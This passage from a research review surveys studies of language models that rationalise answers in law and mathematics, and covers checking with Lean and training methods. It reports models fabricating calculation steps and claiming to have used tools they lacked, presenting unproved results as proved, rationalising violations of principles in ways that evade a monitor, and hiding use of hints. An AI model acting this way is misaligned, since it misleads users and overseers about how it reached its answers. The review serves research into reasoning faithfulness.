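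Numbers can also influence a legal judgment without being part of any reason for it. In a 2006 experiment, legal professionals rolled dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of 3 gave an average sentence of 5.28 months, while those who rolled a total of 9 gave an average of 7.81 months. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) adapted this test for Jev, a model that returns choices and scores instead of text. They gave it the total of two dice and had it rate the appropriate sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months.

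Jev's average sentence was 6.25 months after a total of 3 and 6.55 months after a total of 9. The difference is 0.30 months, or about nine days, which is roughly an eighth of the difference among the professionals. It is statistically reliable because the researchers collected 500 responses for each total. The pattern was uneven, however, and sentences fell slightly as the total rose from 2 to 4. Jev showed anchoring without giving any reasons, so it had no opportunity to defend the sentence or invent support for it.

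Legal models can also defer too much to what they read. Molfetta and colleagues gave models legal texts with subtly altered dates, scope or relationships between laws, and the prompt allowed them to disregard anything that seemed misleading. The models tended to trust these false but official-looking references over what they had learned in training, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. Their verdicts depended on a false authority, but a test that rewarded models simply for changing their verdict with the text would have counted this as good behaviour.

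The opposite problem appears when the law has changed since most of the training text was written. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three systems on Indian contract law. They got 80% to 100% of cases right on two sets covering long-established principles, but only 50% to 70% of the ten cases affected by a 2018 amendment and related developments, where they tended to reproduce the older reasoning. The cough case may have involved a similar pull towards a familiar pattern. The best and worst systems differed by only two answers on the ten cases. Also, a system that doesn't know about an amendment has no contrary evidence to explain away.

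### How much of this is defence of a wrong verdict

None of these experiments shows a model defending a wrong verdict in the sense of the four-part test. The authority swap comes closest, because when the two questions had different correct answers, a model that gave the same verdict both times had to be wrong once. But the model answered the questions in separate runs, so it had no earlier verdict to defend, and the researchers did not check its reasoning for false statements of fact or law. Those cases show that the verdict depended only weakly on the law in question. GPT-4o's switch from legalistic to realist reasons is better evidence that a model fitted its reasons to a verdict, but the precedent supported that verdict.

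The studies also mostly changed the law or the facts that a model received, and then observed the verdict. This method can show whether the verdict depends on the law, as GPT-5's did in the car accident case, but not whether it depends on the reasons the model wrote, because the change could affect the verdict and the reasons separately. To test that, researchers would need to alter the written reasons and let the model continue, as Lanham and colleagues did with the television problem.

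## Mathematics: whether checkable steps prevent false justification

Each step in a mathematical argument either follows from what came before or doesn't, so a reader can often find the exact line where a justification fails. This is harder in law, where lawyers can disagree about whether a supporting claim is false.

Suppose a solver must count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or 6, and guesses 37 before doing any work. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, which add up to 41, but this total counts numbers on both lists twice. To get 37, the solver needs exactly four numbers to be on both lists, so it writes this lemma (an intermediate result that a proof relies on): "A number divisible by both 4 and 6 is divisible by 24." There are four multiples of 24 up to 100, and 41 − 4 = 37.

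The lemma is false, because 12 is divisible by 4 and 6 but not by 24. It is the only error in the argument. The numbers on both lists are the multiples of 12, and there are eight of them, so the correct answer is 33.

The counterexample doesn't show why the solver wrote the lemma. A solver with no answer in mind might have multiplied 4 by 6 out of habit and so arrived at 37. To tell whether the solver instead wrote the lemma to justify an answer it already favoured, a researcher has to know which answer it favoured beforehand, or change that answer and see whether the lemma changes too.

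### What happens after a wrong first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied how much the start of a chain of thought matters. They collected 64 chains for each of 60 questions from the AIME, an American school competition, using two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They cut each chain wherever the model wrote "Alternatively", which usually marks a change of approach. The "first step" is everything before the first "Alternatively" and can be a long passage.

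On average, the first step was closer in meaning to the model's final write-up than any later step was. That alone proves little, because the first step and the write-up both tend to set out the problem, while the steps between them include approaches the model abandoned.

The researchers then made the models answer right after the first step. When this early answer was wrong, the 7-billion-parameter model's final accuracy was 40% lower on average than when it was right, and the gap was wide on both easy and hard questions. But an early answer can be wrong either because the first step contains an error or because the step is unfinished and the model has to guess. The 40% figure includes both cases, so it doesn't measure how well models recover from errors in the first step.

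In a further experiment, the researchers took a correct final write-up, deleted the sentences that gave the answer, and put the rest at the start of a new chain as if it were the model's own first step. In a second version, they planted an error by changing the correct answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. This change lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% and Qwen3-8B's from 71.4% to 37.0%. The rest of the working was intact, so a model that rechecked it could have found the mismatch. The smaller model wrote only slightly more after the altered step than after the correct one, which suggests it did little extra checking.

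Qwen3-8B also ended with a wrong answer more than a quarter of the time when its first step was correct. Its final answer depended less on its first step than the other model's did, but this led it to miss some right answers.

Liao and colleagues also tried discarding poor openings. They generated 64 short openings per question, used a separate model to score them, continued only the 16 with the highest scores, and took the most common final answer. Accuracy stayed about the same as with all 64, with less than 30% of the computation. The method avoids continuing poor openings, but it doesn't help a model that has already started badly.

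Larger models may recover better from a wrong opening. The researchers built a test of 53 competition questions, each with a wrong opening from which two smaller models had failed to recover. Most of the eight models tested lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points of accuracy when they had to continue from the wrong opening. Qwen3-235B, which had the highest score (47.2%), lost nothing. The questions were hard, so most models had little accuracy to lose, and the openings were written by another model, not the one being tested. Even so, the result counts against the idea that an early mistake usually decides the outcome.

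### Right answers without a proof

Arcuschin and colleagues, whose paired questions showed models changing facts to suit an answer, also looked for false justification in harder mathematics. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult American university competition, and kept only the solutions with correct answers. They then used a language model to flag steps that were clearly illogical, necessary to the stated argument, and not acknowledged as illogical anywhere in the solution, and reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

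One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found that n = 1 works. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which would require c² to be 3.5. After trying only this case, it wrote "After careful examination of the constraints" and claimed that there were no solutions for any n ≥ 2.

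The answer is correct, and the missing proof is short. If n is 3 or more, a, b and c must all be even, so halving them gives a smaller solution, which can be halved again, and so on. Positive whole numbers can't keep shrinking forever, so no solution exists. For n = 2, the same argument works using divisibility by 3 instead of 2. Claude wrote a phrase in place of this argument, and a reader who knew the answer might not have noticed the omission.

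The three reasoning models took such shortcuts less often than ordinary models from the same developers, by about 17 percentage points. When the researchers regenerated solutions to problems that had produced a confirmed shortcut, 65% of the new solutions contained one, compared with 18.8% of solutions overall, so the shortcuts were not just random errors. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also classified their own bad steps as illogical when shown them in a new conversation, much as GPT-4 identified the false factors it had given for prime numbers.

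These solutions don't meet the four-part test because their answers were right, but they show that a model can reach an answer by guessing or by trying a few cases and then present it as proved. The study avoided counting honest mistakes by leaving out wrong answers, but this also left out the cases in which a shortcut would do the most harm.

In research mathematics, a false lemma can take the form of a citation. *QED* (2026) reports that in research-level proofs, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 often invented theorems or cited sources that did not contain the result. Such false support is harder to catch than the rule about 24 because the reader has to find the cited work before checking the step.

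### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In a 2025 study in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers traced how groups of features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced one another and the next word, to establish that an answer came before its justification. Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It can't calculate that cosine directly, and the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4.

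Claude gave the cosine as 0.8. The researchers found that it got this number by dividing the user's suggested answer, 4, by 5, the number it was about to multiply the cosine by. When they suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", Claude's response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, Claude changed its reasoning to reach the new one.

The true cosine (in radians) is about 0.755, so the product should be about 3.78. The cosine happens to round to 0.8, so the written step could pass for a real calculation, and only the evidence from inside the network shows where the number came from.

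In the researchers' examples, Claude invented its working only when it couldn't do the calculation. When asked for the square root of 0.64, which it can calculate, it used the square root of 64 and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. When it had to find the cosine without a hint, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have, and the researchers saw no sign of a real calculation.

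The researchers chose these problems with a clear idea of what they would find. They could not explain why Claude used the hint at all. The study shows that a model can work backwards from an answer to construct a step, but not how common this is.

### Proofs of false theorems

A user can also supply a false theorem and ask for a proof. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used a language model to turn 2025 competition problems into plausible but false statements, which an expert then refined. For example, one problem was to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a certain hexagon. The altered version was to prove that the difference is 40, which is false.

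Across 501 such statements, GPT-5 failed to notice the flaw and produced a "proof" 28.5% of the time, the lowest rate of the eleven models tested. DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest, at 70.1%. Most models did worse on harder problems. On the problems that required proofs, GPT-5 "proved" 20.8% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it couldn't.

The researchers also asked a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false statement, and it tried 97.7% of the time. They see this as evidence that the user's framing, not the model's own belief, determines what the model tries to prove. But a model that tries to prove whatever it receives may be unable to tell which statement is true. DeepSeek V3.1's rate fell by 34.4 percentage points when the prompt told it to verify the statement first, which is better evidence that models often fail to check.

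In another test, Petrov and colleagues made the false theorem look like the model's own by asking for a new theorem, replacing the model's reply with a false one, and then asking for a proof. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B were largely unaffected, while the rates for weaker models rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. This fits the finding that models correct a user's mistake more readily than the same mistake in their own response. However, the user still asked for a proof, so the test doesn't separate a model's tendency to defend its own statement from its tendency to follow instructions.

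The newest models do much better on a harder version of this task. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, which uses claims that recent research papers have refuted, such as disproved conjectures. In 168 responses on the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and said in the other 91 that it could not prove the statement.

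Other current models are less reliable. A response earns 3 points for identifying the statement as false, 2 for admitting that the proof is incomplete or that the statement has been changed, 1 for changing the statement without admitting it, and 0 for claiming to prove it. A model that always declined would therefore score 66.7%:

| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
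| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Always declining | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

Gemini 4 Argon averaged 1.19 points out of 3 in October, so at least 40% of its responses must have scored below 2. Most of those responses must have claimed a false proof or altered the statement without saying so, although an openly altered statement also scores only 1 if it is still false. Models that alter a statement sometimes add an assumption and call it "standard", which is a subtle form of false justification because the rest of the proof may be valid.

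Models have improved since BrokenMath, but the size of the improvement is hard to measure because BrokenArXiv uses different statements. It also asks models to *try* to prove each statement, which makes it easier for them to admit failure, and lets them run calculations on a computer.

In both benchmarks, the user introduces the error. Dekoninck and colleagues' final-answer questions are a better guide to how models treat their own errors, because no one suggests an answer. GPT-6 Astra got 13 of the August questions wrong and presented all 13 answers as guesses. This is the opposite of defending a wrong answer, but the warning is useful only if the model doesn't also call most of its correct answers guesses.

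### What a proof checker does to a false lemma

A false step in a proof can go unnoticed, and language models are often lenient graders. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports that human experts passed 67.7% of a set of university-level proofs written by models, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. A proof checker avoids this problem by testing each step mechanically.

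Lean, the most prominent system of this kind, is a programming language in which a person or a model writes definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. To prove in Lean that the answer to the counting problem is 37, a model would have to prove its lemma about 24. No valid proof exists, so the kernel would reject every attempt, however persuasive the accompanying text.

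The model could try to get around this in three ways. It could mark the lemma's missing proof with the placeholder "sorry", or declare the lemma an axiom, but Lean can list everything unproved that a theorem depends on. Or it could turn the lemma into an assumption, as in "If every number divisible by 4 and 6 is divisible by 24, then the answer is 37." The kernel would accept a proof of that statement, which is true but useless because its assumption is false. Someone would have to read the statement to notice the assumption.

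A model that can't find a valid proof therefore fails visibly. On Dekoninck and colleagues' September set of research results to be proved in Lean, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol 35.8%. The models may have favoured many wrong lemmas, but none could earn them credit.

Models can now produce checked proofs of famous open problems. The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers.

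A critic named Nielsen soon pointed out that a condition meant to express a geometric fact was defined as "True", and concluded that the whole proof was a tautology. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, tested this by compiling all 175,187 files, which took 52 hours. Schiller confirmed that the theorem is the standard statement of the hypothesis and depends only on the three axioms used throughout Lean's mathematical library. The condition does appear in the proof, but Schiller found no step that used it to derive anything.

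Nielsen's objection would be serious for an ordinary written proof, where an empty phrase can hide a gap, as "after careful examination of the constraints" did in the Putnam solution. In Lean, an empty condition can't fill a gap, because anything provable from "True" is provable without it. If the argument had needed a real geometric fact at that point, the kernel would have rejected the next step.

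### What the checker leaves open

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement expresses the intended claim. In a simple example from *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026), a library defines "IsPrime" to mean a prime greater than 3. Lean could then verify a proof that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who took "IsPrime" to mean any prime would believe something false, since 2 and 3 are counterexamples.

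*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists other ways to get a statement wrong, such as leaving out an assumption or using natural numbers where the problem needs negative numbers. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. The paper adds that models can find bugs in the software around the kernel and make a bad proof appear to pass. Running several independent checkers on the Riemann proof reduced that risk.

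The assumptions in a checked proof also need scrutiny. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a study of 100 conjectures, includes some checked proofs that assume geometric facts Lean's library can't yet supply. These assumptions are legitimate and clearly labeled, but the proofs establish their conclusions only if the assumed facts are true.

Writing a result in Lean can also reveal that it is false. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) tested its system on an earlier paper by the same researchers about neural causal models. The system proved 20 of the 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired. Neither was a main result, but the researchers had missed both errors when they wrote the paper.

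Ordinary reviewers make mistakes too. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an apparent error in one of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. Software had dropped a bar over a symbol while extracting text from the PDF, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success. The objection was sound for the altered formula, and even supported a counterexample, but the paper's formula was different, so the revised audit withdrew the objection.

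Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish between the theorem proved in Lean, the theorem stated in the paper and the achievement claimed for it. Reviewers of another of the ten results found no error in the proof but had reservations about how the paper described its originality. Lean can't settle questions of originality, and it doesn't check the English that a model writes around a proof. A model could submit a valid proof, summarise it incorrectly and give a false account of how it found the proof, just as Claude added 36 and 59 correctly and then described a method it hadn't used.

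## What training and independent checks can change

Lean rejects a false step even when the conclusion is true. Developers usually train reasoning models with a looser test, in which the reward depends only on the final answer:

reward = 1 if the final answer is correct, 0 if it is not

Suppose two responses to the earlier problem about numbers divisible by 4 or 6 both answer 33. One correctly subtracts the eight numbers counted twice from 41. The other claims that half of any list of even numbers is divisible by 4, so half of the 16 multiples of 6 must have been counted twice. That rule is false, since 2, 6 and 10 are all even and none is divisible by 4, but both responses earn a score of 1.

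A common training method called GRPO samples several responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. If the group contains these two responses and two wrong ones, the average reward is 0.5, and training strengthens the false rule as much as the sound argument.

Rewarding only correct final answers discourages a model from defending a wrong answer to the end. But the model may still learn to invent support on questions where it happens to be right, then do the same where it is wrong.

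### What outcome rewards do to reasoning

False steps often earn rewards when the final answer is correct. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions that Qwen3-8B wrote without extended reasoning. In solutions with a correct answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, though some may have been attempts that the model later corrected. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that invalid reasoning very rarely led to a right answer in mathematics, but often did when models judged which of two responses was better, a task on which a guess is right half the time. False justifications are therefore more likely to earn a reward when a question has few possible answers.

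In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training makes models rely on their reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. They measured "causal importance" by cutting the reasoning short at each point and comparing the probability of the model's final answer with its probability after the full reasoning. If the answer is already 95% likely before any reasoning and stays that likely throughout, the score is close to zero.

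Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. The reasoning on these tasks added little. On tasks where it was also too vague for another model to recover the answer, a version of Qwen trained to answer directly did about 5 percentage points better on average. Outcome rewards can evidently preserve or increase post hoc reasoning. But a model that can answer without reasoning will also score low on causal importance, so the result doesn't show that training taught the model to defend wrong answers.

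Outcome rewards can encourage revision when a model can't succeed without it. *BODHI* (2026) placed models in about 2,500 maze positions where the only way to the goal was to reverse the last move. Models rewarded in training for correct results were more likely to reverse than models trained to imitate another model's solutions.

### When training conflicts with instructions

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, show more directly that training can produce rationalisation. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in five separate settings, rewarding it in one for complying with harmful requests and in the others for recommending a safe option, a risky option, an immediate payoff or a delayed one. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and training favoured the highest-scoring response over the lowest-scoring one.

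They then tested the models on new prompts with a "constitution", a list of principles that opposed what the models had learned. For example, a model trained to recommend delayed payoffs was given principles that favoured immediate ones. As training progressed, the models followed the principles less often and increasingly reinterpreted them to justify what they did. One model wrote that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism. Another, whose principles favoured long-term benefit, recommended the immediate reward, reasoning that "I may not even need it in a year".

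Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated, or working towards a conclusion the model already favours). The ratings rose over training in all five settings. One of the researchers also rated 50 examples from one setting, matching Gemini's score on 27 and coming within one point on 46. These justifications also made a small monitoring model more likely to miss violations of the principles.

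In every setting except harmful requests, the main prompt told the model to state which answer it thought was correct before going through the principles, which invites post hoc reasoning. With a stricter prompt, the models followed the principles more often, but in most settings their compliance still fell during training, though less smoothly. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

If an answer counts as wrong when it breaks the instructions, the clearest examples meet the four-part test, because the model misstates a principle in its prompt and keeps its answer. However, the researchers deliberately rewarded the behaviour that the principles would later forbid. They ask whether a dataset with only 5% of such examples would have a similar effect, but they didn't test it.

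### Training a model to justify an answer it has seen

Researchers seldom know for certain that a model's reasoning is post hoc. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-3-7B-Think to produce reasoning that they knew was post hoc. They used 5,000 examples of each of three tasks: rearranging a string of ones and zeros, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected area in a grid. The prompt gave the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to go with it.

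Their main measure, necessity, compares the probability of the answer with the reasoning (p) and without it (q):

necessity = (ln p − ln q) / −(ln p + ln q)

If the answer has a probability of 0.9 with the reasoning and 0.1 without it, necessity is 0.91. If the two probabilities are equal, necessity is 0. Liu and colleagues expected necessity to fall as the model learned to justify answers it had seen, and it fell relative to the starting model on all three tasks. Two other measures replaced the reasoning, one with a paraphrase and the other with reasoning about an unrelated task. These were designed for other problems, such as reasoning written in code, and the researchers made no firm prediction about how post hoc reasoning would affect them.

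This case was easy to detect because the correct answer was still in the prompt when the researchers removed the reasoning, so the model could copy it. The training examples also contained sound reasoning for correct answers, and the model didn't need to invent anything. The measure can therefore detect reasoning that a model doesn't need, but the researchers didn't test whether it can detect a false justification.

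The formula can also mislead when both probabilities are high. If removing the reasoning lowers the probability of an answer from 0.99 to 0.90, necessity is 0.83, even though the model would still give the same answer 90% of the time.

### Rewarding a better second answer

If an outcome reward doesn't teach revision, a developer can reward revision itself. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) introduced SCoRe, an early method of this kind. The model solves a problem, receives a message saying that there might be an error, and answers again. The message is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong.

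Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts failed to teach correction, because the model could earn just as much on the training problems by improving its first answer and then leaving it alone. It soon stopped changing its answers. SCoRe first trains the model to improve its second answer while holding its first answers close to those of the original model. It then trains both attempts together and adds a bonus to the second:

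bonus = α × (second reward − first reward)

With α = 2, the totals are:

| First answer | Second answer | Rewards for the two answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0 + 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 + 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 + 0 | −2 | −1 |

A model could in principle exploit this by getting its first answer wrong on purpose, since a corrected mistake earns more than two right answers. That doesn't seem to have happened, because first answers improved too. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 mathematics problems, as percentages of all problems:

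| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating pairs of wrong and corrected answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The second attempt lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and raised the SCoRe model's by 4.4, an improvement of 15.6. Of this, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The trained model still failed to correct about 85% of its wrong first answers. On programming problems, where the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, more of the gain came from correcting wrong answers. Changes from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and changes from right to wrong fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

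Later work has refined the reward and the training data. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the highest reward for a successful correction, then applies increasing penalties for a revision that fails to fix a wrong answer, a needless change to a right answer, and a change that makes a right answer wrong. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) found that vision-language models rarely correct themselves during ordinary training, so they have little to learn from and settle into keeping their first response. It therefore builds training examples by pairing wrong responses with right ones.

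In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), models attempt a problem repeatedly with their earlier failures in view, then train on what they learned with those failures removed from the prompt. On science questions, the chance that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct would follow a wrong answer with a right one rose from about 29% to 51%. The model had trained on these questions, however, so part of the gain may come from having learned the answers.

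### Training models to backtrack

The methods above apply only once an answer is complete, and by then the model may have built a long argument on an early mistake. Ordinary training examples lack corrections, so *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) keeps failed attempts in its training data and trains the model to choose whether to continue, backtrack or finish.

*LogicTrack* (2026) uses a formal logic solver to build about 6,000 examples of reasoning that goes wrong and is then corrected. In the simplest kind, a correct opening is followed by one wrong step, a special marker, and the correct continuation. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) instead trains a model to prefer correcting a mistake over continuing from it. Both methods address the pattern behind snowballing, in which a model builds on its own mistake. Reinforcement learning alone may not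 be enough. It failed on Sudoku in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), so the researchers trained models on examples with up to ten backtracks each before applying it.

*Re²* (2026) lets a model abandon its reasoning and start again. The reward for restarting is the success rate of attempts with other openings. If those attempts succeed 40% of the time, the reward for restarting is 0.4, which encourages the model to restart when its current reasoning would succeed only 10% of the time and discourages it from restarting when that reasoning would succeed 80% of the time.

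A model can also check each step before adding it to the text. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) trains a model to accept or reject each new step and to write another after a rejection. Across three reasoning models and five mathematics tests, average accuracy rose by 5.4 to 10.1 percentage points, and the models generated 1.21 to 1.40 times as much text. The accuracy gains are net of any right answers the method lost. But it is hard to tell which steps to reject. Even with 16 continuations from before a step and 16 from after it, the researchers could confirm a change in the chance of success in only 2.3% to 24.0% of cases.

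### Rewarding reasoning that affects the answer

Another approach is to reward reasoning that the answer depends on. When Yu and colleagues added their measure of causal importance to the reward, the measure rose and accuracy stayed about the same. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a serious side effect of the same reward in a different model, Gemma 3 4B. The trained model wrote an average of 316 tokens (short pieces of text) per response, compared with 1,890 under an outcome reward, and only 30% of its reasoning explicitly derived the answer. A model can raise this measure by writing so little useful reasoning that its answer is partly a guess, because cutting the text easily changes a guess.

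*CRoS* avoids this by shuffling the lines of the reasoning without removing any:

score = ln P(answer | original order) − average of ln P(answer | shuffled order)

If the first term is −0.2 and two shuffled versions give −0.6 and −1.0, the score is 0.6. Only correct responses can earn this extra reward. The researchers trained the model on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. They also planted hints, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and checked whether the model mentioned the hint when it changed the answer:

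| Reward added to the outcome reward | Accuracy on new puzzles | Admitted using the hint | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 18.8% | 0.139 |
| Causal importance, measured by cutting | 34.2% | 10.7% | 0.191 |
| Change of answer after a planted mistake | 43.0% | 16.1% | 0.159 |
| Shuffled order (*CRoS*) | 46.8% | 34.0% | 0.218 |

*CRoS* gave the best accuracy and the most honest reasoning, but also the most sycophancy, and it made the model less likely to decline questions it couldn't answer. If the sycophancy score is roughly the share of answers that a hint changed, then hints changed about 14% of answers without acknowledgement under *CRoS*, compared with 11% under the outcome reward alone. This share can rise even when the model acknowledges a larger proportion of the changes, if hints change more of its answers overall.

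The third row of the table shows that faithfulness and correction can conflict. The reward in that row is higher when a model's answer changes after researchers plant a mistake in its reasoning, and lower when the model corrects the mistake. After this training, the share of responses with words that suggest self-correction, such as "wait" or "actually", fell from 18% to 12%.

Rewarding faithfulness may also fail to help. *Why2Speak* found that a faithfulness reward brought no measurable improvement over a reward for accuracy alone. The model could increase its reward by making its answer depend on whether any reasoning was present, regardless of what the reasoning said. Results also varied more between repeated training runs than between rewards, which is a reason for caution about all the studies here that trained each model only once.

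Training can also grade the reasoning steps directly. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) scores solutions against a list of requirements for each problem. Compared with training on the final answer alone, this improved accuracy and reduced "Miracle Steps" (jumps to a right answer without a valid derivation) by 71%. *FaithMed* (2026) does something similar in medicine, rewarding each step for following the available evidence. These methods come closest to penalising a false justification, but they depend on a grader that can recognise one.

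### More reasoning from the same model

A model trained to revise its answers still has to judge its own work. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) examined how well models do this and whether other models would judge the work better. Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model.

They first asked models for an answer without reasoning, then had them reason in full about the same question. The last column gives the share of initial errors that the model repeated exactly:

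| Model | Test | Wrong without reasoning | Same wrong answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 52.29% | 26.23% |
| Qwen3-8B | DetectBench (hidden clues) | 43.53% | 35.54% |
| Qwen3-8B | MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 42.00% | 61.90% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | MMLU-Pro | 41.43% | 32.41% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | DetectBench | 39.07% | 34.86% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | MuSR | 37.50% | 58.67% |

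The larger model was no better at escaping its initial errors on MMLU-Pro and only slightly better on the other two tests. But a model can repeat an error without defending it, because a false belief about the facts would produce the same answer twice. Some MuSR questions also have only three options, so a model that got one wrong twice, independently, would repeat its first answer half the time by chance. On MMLU-Pro, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from about 48% to 71%, so it corrected far more errors than it introduced.

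Shen and Yao also sampled 20 answers to each question and took a majority vote. When the vote was wrong, the wrong answers often agreed with one another, and sometimes all of them did. Some agreement is inevitable, since a wrong answer can win the vote only if many of the samples share it. Still, this agreement explains why asking the same model again often doesn't help.

In a third test, they recorded the answer Qwen3-8B favoured partway through its reasoning, once the model was confident, and compared it with the final answer. When the two differed, they showed the model both without saying which came first. The model chose the later answer in 97.7% of these cases on MuSR and 95.1% on MMLU-Pro. When only the earlier answer was right, the model chose it in none of about 18 cases on MuSR and one of about 15 on MMLU-Pro.

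The model failed to return to an earlier answer that was right, which is almost the opposite of sticking to a first answer. A preference for its own work doesn't explain this, because three other models that read the same two pieces of reasoning also chose the later answer more than 90% of the time by majority vote. When the researchers replaced both pieces with summaries of about equal length, that share fell to 69.8% on MuSR and 61.7% on MMLU-Pro. The models seem to have favoured the longer and more complete argument.

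### Asking models that have not seen either answer

Shen and Yao's remedy, DIA, treats these conflicts as a warning sign. If the intermediate and final answers agree, or the model never became confident partway through, DIA keeps the final answer. If the two answers differ, three other models (DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini) solve the question without seeing either answer or any of the reasoning. If at least two of them agree on a third answer, DIA uses that one. Otherwise, it uses whichever of the two original answers got more votes.

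In one problem, Qwen3-4B had to find the smallest value of (x³ + 2y³ + 4z³) / xyz for positive x, y and z. It reached the right answer, 6, partway through its reasoning, but then assumed that all three must be equal and changed its answer to 7. The other models answered 6, 7 and 6, so the vote restored the right answer.

Shen and Yao compared DIA with an exchange, in which four models read one another's answers, revise once and vote. They also tried two forms of fine-tuning, or further training. They sampled eight responses to each training question and trained the model on its own correct ones, then in a second stage trained it to prefer correct responses over wrong ones. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, as percentages of correct answers:

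| Test | Reasoning alone | Trained on correct responses | With preference training added | Exchange | DIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 71.43 | 68.57 | 70.57 | 75.14 | 75.14 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 59.09 | – | – | 61.62 | 61.11 |
| DetectBench | 68.46 | 68.10 | 67.74 | 69.53 | 69.53 |
| MuSiQue | 64.00 | 63.67 | 64.00 | 62.67 | 68.67 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 86.50 | 88.00 | 88.00 | 88.50 | 89.00 |
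| MATH | 98.00 | 97.33 | – | 98.00 | 97.67 |
| MuSR | 60.00 | 63.50 | 63.50 | 62.50 | 63.50 |

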